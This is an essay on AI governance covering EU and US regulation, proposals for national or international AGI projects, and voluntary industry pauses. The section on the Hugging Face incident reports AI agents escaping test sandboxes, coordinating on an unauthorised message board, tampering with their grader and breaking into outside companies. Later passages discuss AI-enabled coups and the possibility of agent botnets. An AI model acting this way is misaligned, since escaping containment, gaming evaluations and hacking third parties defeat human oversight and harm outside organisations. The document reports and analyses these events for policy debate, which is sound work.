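The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wrote about them on LinkedIn. The office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies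 that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues.

The requests followed incidents over the summer in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. On November 6 the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said the companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

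A duty to report incidents has limited value if the company has not noticed them. The Commission is therefore building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), to examine the most advanced models without relying on their makers' accounts. By November, the only enforcement steps it had announced against frontier developers were requests for information, though Virkkunen said investigations could follow.

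Staffing may limit enforcement. According to Soares, the AI Office had 145 employees in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission wanted 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Enforcement also has political consequences. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

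The Act's main weakness in controlling the pace of AI is that it largely regulates models that reach the market. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the rules would not apply during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. The article predicts legal disputes over this broad reading. Even if the Commission wins them, the Act would apply to a model in testing only after a test had gone wrong.

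The exclusion matters because AI that speeds up AI research does so inside the laboratories. It is partial, since the duty to notify can arise before release, and the Commission's guidelines also cover a model used internally if it is essential to a product or service for others. A developer could still use an unreleased model for months to design its successor without offering either model in Europe. In November the AI Office presented an assessment of the automation of AI research to the Act's advisory forum, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

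### What the Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, which help make decisions about people or keep products safe, but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), rules for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit, education and policing now begin on December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts begin on August 2, 2028.

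Legislators delayed the rules because the technical standards and some of the national authorities that would enforce them were not ready on time. As a result, job applicants and borrowers must wait longer for protection, and suppliers can sell for longer without the new duties. Suppliers also have a reason to launch early, because a system already on the market when the rules begin is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

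Since December 2, 2026, the Omnibus has also banned the sale and use in the EU of AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban is a clear decision about direction, because the legislature prohibited these systems outright instead of asking suppliers to document their risks.

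### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

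SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It protects employees who report safety concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that earns billions.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and also applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will supervise them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

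Illinois's SB 315 provides a stronger check than SB 53 by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Under SB 53, a developer writes its own framework, and the public has to judge whether the developer followed it. An auditor with access to internal records could catch a company that publishes good rules and ignores them. However, an audit is not a licence, and an annual one may come after a developer has released several models.

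Two more California bills deal with the people who check AI systems. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and given developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. Neither proposal would have forced a developer to delay a release.

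The legislatures of California and New York had both passed stronger rules that would have restricted the release of models, but the governors stopped them. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The first version of New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban on release, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines by 90% and brought the text close to SB 53.

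### The fight over preemption

Preemption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. Technology companies want it because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, 131 of which were enacted. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also reports the group's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate rests on the CCIA's own assumptions, and nearly all of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

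Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. Republicans tried again in November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December Trump instead issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous.

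An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may still lead a state to change one. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

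The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The version they introduced in July covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would bar states from adding requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

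After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan proposed turning this ceiling into a floor, so that stricter state laws would survive and only weaker ones would be overridden. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet accepted the changes. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. That would cover the laboratory work that the EU's rules mostly miss, but it would only make the acceleration visible.

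*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that any new federal law must survive Trump's veto. The Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities to override one. For now, the state laws stand. A federal minimum standard would not give the companies the single rulebook they want, because they would still have to meet the strictest state's rules.

Both sides make a democratic argument. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that a law made in Sacramento or Albany can become national policy in practice, since a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for each state. Texans would then live under rules that Californians chose. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied to calls for preemption that states are acting because Congress has not. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the June draft's freeze,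 in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). His argument is stronger while there is no federal law, because without the state laws developers would set the rules for Texans themselves.

### Do the rules delay access?

Several AI products have launched later in the EU than elsewhere. Google opened its chatbot Bard to people in the US and Britain in March 2023 and to most of the world in May, but not to the EU. The Irish data protection authority said Google had not given it enough information about privacy. Google launched Bard in the EU on July 13, after giving users more information and control.

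Meta's delay was longer. In June 2024 it postponed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, after the same regulator asked it not to train its models on Europeans' posts. It released a text-only version there in March 2025. In July 2024 Meta also said it would withhold from Europe its next Llama models that handle images as well as text, blaming "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

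Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its AI features, Apple Intelligence, in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. American iPhone users got the first features that October and Europeans the following spring. The law may not explain the whole delay, since the spring update also added support for several European languages. Apple was also in a dispute with the Commission over the law, which gave it a reason to emphasise the law's drawbacks for users.

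The objection is therefore correct about European regulation in general, but much weaker against the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which did not apply until August 2025. The companies' complaints mostly concerned privacy and competition law. Expecting the AI Act may have made them more cautious, but these cases are not evidence of that. The most abrupt loss of access came when an order from Washington cut Europeans off from Fable 5 overnight.

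### Do the rules serve the largest companies?

Regulatory capture can occur when large AI companies favour costly rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, or when they make sure that the rules require little of them.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging start-ups, as Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reports. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 the month before. But the law's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which include Anthropic and its largest competitors but almost no start-ups. A smaller company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations has only lighter duties, such as publishing a basic report on the model and reporting incidents.

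The European exemptions work in a similar way. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then it has to document only its own changes. Small companies also have the right to demand information about a model they build on and to complain to the AI Office if its provider breaks the rules. The burden is harder to justify for a non-profit that releases a very large open-source model, because it has the same safety duties as OpenAI but may have no revenue to pay for them.

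Keith reports that Matt Schruers, the head of the CCIA, argued that inconsistent state laws burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. His examples included laws on age verification and differing definitions of AI products. This is a fair criticism of state laws as a whole, but it applies little to frontier laws, which small businesses rarely have to follow.

The evidence is better for the second form of capture. Politicians removed the bans on release but kept the disclosure requirements, and SB 813 as introduced offered companies protection from lawsuits if they obtained a voluntary certificate. Transformer reported that Senator Cynthia Lummis said OpenAI's president agreed with her bill to give AI companies immunity from some civil claims, and that the industry was funding political groups to promote favourable regulation.

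Even so, the industry does not get everything it wants. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the CCIA had asked him to veto it, and Congress has not granted the companies preemption. They have had more success in keeping control over when they release their systems. Virkkunen said in October that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Under the laws now in force, the company usually decides first whether to release a system, and a regulator can only respond.

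## Proposals for government-run AI development

Lawmakers in Europe and the American states have let companies build AI. Some writers want the state to build transformative AI or take charge of the companies that do. No government is publicly known to run a frontier AI project, and existing publicly funded models are much smaller than frontier models, so the debate relies heavily on forecasts and comparisons with older state projects.

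### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known version of the idea comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. He expected superintelligence to follow soon after, and thought a lead of a few months in developing it could decide a war.

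Aschenbrenner expected AI to improve until officials could no longer ignore it. A frightening event, such as a model hacking critical systems on its own, would then change attitudes in Washington. The leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge, Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government could work with the companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing, without having to own them. He presented this mainly as a prediction but also called such a government project the only sane option.

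The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, by his account for seeking outside comments on a safety document. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, so he stood to gain if investors came to share his views. Kannegieter (2024) wrote on the legal site Lawfare that the forecast's assumptions needed more scrutiny.

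Part of Aschenbrenner's sequence had happened by late 2026. AI models could find and exploit serious software flaws, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The government responded with an export order, voluntary testing and an accord with developers, but it did not merge the laboratories. His deadline has not passed, but officials may see less need to run a laboratory when they can force its models off the market with a letter.

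Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalization usually starts with subsidies, government contracts, export controls and equity stakes rather than a seizure, and that by this definition it has already begun. The definition reflects a real growth in state influence, but it puts a research subsidy in the same category as a takeover. Under a stricter test, based on who owns the trained model and who can dismiss the managers, the leading American laboratories are still private.

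### The Manhattan Project comparison

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs for the US government during the Second World War. Aschenbrenner uses it to show that a government can be slow for years and then move very fast. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for research funding and at first got only $6,000. The full-scale effort began in December 1941, and the bombs were ready less than four years later.

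*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The White House has also linked the Manhattan Project to its Genesis Mission, according to the economic historian Adam Tooze in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*. However, the Genesis Mission applies AI to scientific research and does not take over the companies that make AI. Several developers have committed $2.4 billion in computing power to it, according to *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), a Townhall opinion column arguing that the president should direct the programme towards curing cancer.

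One large difference is that the US government started and ran the atomic project and understood the science, as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out. In AI, private companies have the models and most of the expertise. Tooze adds that the main figures today are businessmen with large conflicts of interest, whereas scientists, soldiers and officials built the bomb. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

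Ownership would also be a practical problem. No company sold atomic bombs in 1941, so the government had no business to buy out. Anthropic alone was valued at almost $1 trillion in 2026. A government that wanted Anthropic's models would need the owners' consent, an enormous payment or a legal power that the owners would fight in court.

Aschenbrenner replies that many civilian technologies began in military programmes. Boeing built bombers with the military before it used the technology in the 707 airliner, and nuclear power came after the atomic bomb. He expects companies to develop civilian uses of superintelligence "once the initial peril has passed". He gives no date, so the public could wait a long time for access.

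### The premises and the objections

Much of Aschenbrenner's argument rests on security. He thinks Chinese spies could copy a laboratory's methods and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He believes no private company could resist a determined state without strict staff vetting, guarded data centres and help from American intelligence agencies. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that all the frontier laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party already has access to them.

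The government could provide this protection without merging the companies. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that the government could secure several laboratories or require them to meet high security standards. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, whereas if several companies held equally dangerous models, a thief would need to steal from only the least secure one. But a single project would also be a more valuable target and might provoke attacks sooner. State control does not guarantee secrecy either, as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed atomic bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

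Proposals for a single government project also rest on the race with China. One project could pool the West's chips and researchers, which might lengthen the American lead. The US could then give up some of that lead to spend more time on safety. But China might respond by merging its own efforts, and bureaucracy might slow the Americans down. Forethought also thinks that leaders who had justified the project as a race would find it politically harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

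*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* examines which difficult step in AI development the US could stop China from reproducing. The software that companies build around a model is unlikely to be that step, since the author's start-up made an effective version with a few engineers in a few months. If the difficult step is making advanced chips, the US can restrict chip exports without taking over any laboratories.

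Aschenbrenner's third premise is that a start-up should not hold so much power. He compares private control of superintelligence to giving Elon Musk final command of the nuclear arsenal. He argues that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American government for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested".

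These restraints depend on people knowing what the government is doing. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until Roosevelt had died. Aschenbrenner sees the problem and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials. That would let senators reject a bad candidate, but not see what the project did afterwards.

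Distrust of AI executives also leads people with quite different politics to want a state takeover. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that "oligarchs" should not control. Adam Thierer opposes government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observing that every major technological revolution produces calls for it. This is a reason to examine such calls closely, but some of them were right, as with nuclear weapons, which few people today want private companies to own.

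Aschenbrenner's last premise is that ordinary regulation would be too slow for an intelligence explosion. Someone might have to decide within days whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety tests were ambiguous, while China was catching up. He thinks only a government chain of command could take such decisions seriously enough, but admits he is not confident that a government project would be competent.

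Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are more pessimistic about both options. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI. They judge the risk of losing control of AI to be equally high under a US national project and under lightly regulated companies. A national project would, they think, be better at keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, but would carry a higher risk of war and of lasting authoritarian rule. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that someone can fear superintelligence as much as Aschenbrenner does and still not want the state to build it.

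### National, international or investor-owned

The main alternatives to a national project are an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics organisation, and "open global investment", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). In this model, private companies would build AGI under government oversight, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them.

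| Design | Who controls the models | Who may use them | Who can remove the people in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | The US government, probably through contractors | The military and government first, civilians later | The president, whom voters can replace |
| International laboratory like CERN | A council of member states | Whoever the treaty allows | The council |
| Open global investment | Company managers, within limits the host government sets | Customers the company accepts and the host government permits | Shareholders, according to their votes |

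Each CERN member state has one vote on the council, which can dismiss the director-general by a two-thirds majority. A small country would therefore have more influence in an AI laboratory modeled on CERN than in either of the other designs. But CERN publishes its results, and doing the same with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be reckless. The AI laboratory would need secrecy, and Bostrom doubts that one with staff from all over the world could keep its secrets. He also points out that the laboratory would not stop companies or countries from running rival projects. Both objections seem right, although Bostrom is arguing for a competing design.

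Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a smaller membership to try to solve these problems. Its model is Intelsat, the treaty organisation that built a global satellite network and gave members votes according to their investment. The US would found the project with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. These countries either already share intelligence or are essential to making chips. The members would ban all other frontier AI training on their territory and hire one or more companies to develop AGI.

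The US would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or setting its goals, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. To stop the US from seizing the project, every founder would have access to a kill switch for the data centres and hold part of the encrypted weights. Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would receive cheap, restricted access and a share of the equity. The note admits that having so few founders is unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to keep one country from deciding everything.

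This design would first speed AI up, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than otherwise, to build a lead that the members could later use to slow down. That is a gamble, because the acceleration is certain even if the members never slow down. The design also depends on the US accepting limits that its allies could enforce, which looks unlikely after a year in which it cut those allies off from Fable 5 without consulting them.

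Bostrom proposes much less change. He calls his proposal "basically the status quo" and says he does not hold it with great conviction. He wants companies to sell shares as widely as possible, including to citizens and governments of rival countries. The host government could still block unsafe products, but it would promise not to nationalize the companies. Foreign investors would then gain from an American success and lose from sabotage.

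Bostrom supports the claim that a company open to all investors would be fairer than a national project by comparing Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to almost 1 (one person has everything). Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned a national project equally and everyone else owned nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the coefficient for global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, so ownership of the company would be somewhat less unequal.

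The gap is small, and the second figure is a guess based on the distribution of wealth. The comparison is also different within the US, where the richest 1% own 54% of public equities but have only 1% of the votes. Most people in poor countries would get very little from either arrangement. Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them.

Votes may be distributed even less equally than profits. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000. If founders' shares made up just 1% of the total, their holders would cast 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91%. Other shareholders could collect dividends but could not vote anyone out. Bostrom says the numbers are only examples and that both profits and votes should ideally be widely distributed. But many founders of technology companies have kept control through such shares.

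Owning shares would not guarantee access either. In June 2026, foreigners who owned stock in an American AI company had no more right to use Fable 5 than other foreigners. Bostrom accepts that a host government might restrict sales abroad, and he expects rivals such as China to keep building their own AI for that reason.

### Does one project make a seizure of power easier?

A coup normally needs many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the state running, and either group can refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work and obey whoever controls it. *AI-enabled coups* warns that company executives or government officials could demand exclusive access to the best systems on security grounds. In the extreme case, one person would command millions of superintelligent AI systems.

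Forethought's 2024 note gives several reasons why a single project would make this more likely. Competing companies have to sell their best models to keep up with each other, so outsiders have AI nearly as good as what the companies use themselves. A project without rivals could keep its best models to itself. Rivals also have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, such as secretly training a model to be loyal to one person. Amazon's researchers did this kind of outside checking when they found the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. Finally, a single project would probably work very closely with the president, which would join two centres of power that might otherwise restrain each other.

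The danger remains if the laboratories stay private. Aschenbrenner thinks the head of a company with superintelligence could overthrow the government without the staff's help, because AI would already have replaced most of them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that in a fast enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI would determine what happens next. Several projects can check each other only while they remain close in ability, so if one pulls far ahead in a few weeks, the others offer little protection, whoever owns them.

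The main argument for a single project is that racing is dangerous. A company that pauses to test its model may fall behind a less careful one. More projects also mean more chances for a disaster. If each project independently has a 5% chance of building an AI it cannot control, the chance that at least one of four does so is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%.

That calculation assumes that a merged project would be as risky as each of the projects it replaced. A merged project might be safer because it has no domestic rival, or more dangerous because it is racing China with ten times the computing power. Forethought adds that competition can improve safety when companies examine each other's models or publish safety research to look responsible. Governments can also limit a race by regulating all the companies in it.

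One compromise would let a single project train the most powerful models while many companies adapt them and compete to sell access, giving the public a choice of suppliers. However, Forethought points out that this would only be a policy, which a project with enormous power could abandon. A company that depends on sales to survive has a stronger reason to keep selling access.

The 2024 note concludes that centralising AI development is probably harmful on balance, mainly because it concentrates power, but stresses how uncertain this is. The organisation's 2026 note tentatively prefers an international project to private development. The two positions are compatible if the number of projects matters less than whether outsiders can stop the people who run them. A purely American project does worst by that measure, because its managers would answer to the same president who commands the army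 and the police.

### What governments have built so far

Switzerland has built one of the most open public models. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. The developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, whereas most companies that release weights keep their training data secret.

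Training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training Apertus took roughly 6 × 10^24 operations. That is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about one-sixteenth of the level at which California counts a developer as a frontier developer. The training run used about six million chip-hours on a public supercomputer. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, it would have cost $12 million to $18 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments. At its release, Apertus performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024. Nobody can count its users exactly, because anyone can download it and run it privately.

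India mostly pays for computing power and lets companies build the models. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of about ₹10,372 crore, then roughly $1.25 billion. By late 2025 it offered start-ups, researchers and public bodies about 38,000 chips for about ₹65 an hour each, less than a dollar. It also chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a model for Indian languages. According to Kalash, the government may take a small stake in Sarvam in return.

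These sums are tiny compared with what leading AI companies raise. Anthropic's share listing alone raised about 65 times India's five-year budget. The European Union has larger plans. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four AI "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. The gigafactories would supply computing power to European developers, who would still have to find researchers, data and customers.

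Some advocates want public infrastructure of this kind to go much further. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim points to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that took over the region's hydroelectric power after Congress refused to lease a government dam to Henry Ford. Cheap public electricity then helped the region grow. A public computing agency could likewise stop a few companies from deciding who gets chips and at what price. But computing power is less interchangeable than electricity. A three-year-old AI chip is a poor substitute for a new one, so a public agency would have to keep buying new chips to stay useful.

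### How China steers its developers

China's leading models come from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, not from a state laboratory. The state influences these companies through plans, funding, permission to launch and, in some cases, part-ownership. A 2017 national plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In August 2025 the government added a target of having more than 70% of the country using AI agents and smart devices by 2027.

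China's rules on the direction of AI are stricter than those in Europe or the US. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company tests its model on 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The questions cover discrimination and privacy as well as threats to the political system. This procedure gives the state a say before release that the European Commission lacks, but the state uses it largely to control models' output.

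Even a very small ownership stake can give a state influence over a company. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a seat on its board. Some Western reformers, by contrast, propose that the state hold a passive stake.

Political goals can also slow a company down. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from China's Huawei instead of America's Nvidia. The training run failed for technical reasons, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips, and the model came out late. If the report is right, the state accepted slower development to make the industry less dependent on the US.

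### Whether public building has widened access

Public projects have helped people who build or study AI more than those who want to use it. An Indian start-up can rent chips it could not otherwise afford, and a researcher can examine how Apertus learned from its data. Apertus also supports Romansh, which companies had little commercial reason to do. But cheap chips are of no direct use to a farmer or a nurse, and none of these programmes offers the public a model close to the frontier.

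The clearest benefit of a public model is protection against losing access. The US government could not have switched off Apertus in June 2026, because anyone who had downloaded it could keep running it. A hospital in Lyon that lost Fable 5 could have used Apertus to summarise documents or translate for patients. But Apertus would not have found the software flaws that the hospital's security team used Fable 5 to find, and Europe has no public model that could.

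## Companies that slow themselves down

The companies that own the frontier models can delay the next one without anyone's permission. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models or training runs, and both asked for common rules that would make their competitors take similar care. Early that year, Anthropic had withdrawn a previous promise to stop.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, links what the company may build to the safeguards it has. The policy used to commit Anthropic to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate, but a rewritten version, effective February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

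Anthropic could change the promise because no customer or citizen had a right to enforce it. The new condition removes the pause when a rival is close behind, which is when a company is most tempted to take risks. Anthropic later argued that a pause by one developer only changes who leads, which would explain both the revision and why the company spent the autumn asking for a slowdown that covered everyone.

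### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 AI agents took part, roughly 95% of them running an unreleased research model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. The agents escaped the sandboxes, or sealed-off computing environments, meant to contain them. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to tamper with the system grading them. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, whose site hosts AI models and data.

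The agents got in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company’s latest AI model*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scoring worked, not at stealing the answers.

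Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

OpenAI responded in August with its two-week pause in reinforcement learning and its restrictions on Astra, which mostly moved computing power to other models. In September it suspended training and testing of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, links the suspension to a series of incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. On September 28 OpenAI halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

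Nobody ordered OpenAI to do any of this. Its managers decided when the danger justified slowing down, and they had that authority because the company owns the models. The decision delayed customers' access to a better product and gave some protection to people who might have suffered from another escaped agent, but neither group took part in it.

### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also thought a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage if it were more capable and ignored its instructions in the same way. He feared that within 6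 to 12 months such agents might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei saw little point in a slowdown when others proposed one in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on safety work before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He does not want developers to stop training models, and expects that progress "will still seem fast".

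His first step is to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to each frontier company. They would report incidents, study how the company trains its models and check whether it follows its own safety practices. Bank regulators already place supervisors inside some large banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.

The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Such limits could apply to the computing power used in a training run, or to the use of AI models to build better ones. Amodei acknowledged that parts of this would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust law. In the third step, the US and other democracies would seek whatever agreements they can verify with authoritarian governments.

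This order puts checking before agreement because a company that slows down needs to know that its competitors are doing so too, and it can't take their word for it. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett had earlier proposed a scheme that started from tests of the models instead. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would pause, and the others would pause related work.

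### Why careful companies race

A simple model with invented numbers shows why companies that fear a disaster may still refuse to slow down alone. Two companies share a market worth 100. If there is no disaster, each gets 50 when both slow down or both race, but when only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each company that races adds a probability *q* of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, so the probability is 2*q* if both race.

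| One company's expected payoff | Its rival paces | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It paces | 50 | 20(1 − *q*) |
| It races | 80(1 − *q*) | 50(1 − 2*q*) |

If its rival paces itself, a company does better by racing when 80(1 − *q*) > 50, which means *q* < 0.375. If its rival races, the company does better by racing when 50(1 − 2*q*) > 20(1 − *q*), which simplifies to 30 > 80*q* and gives the same threshold. So when *q* is below 0.375, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does.

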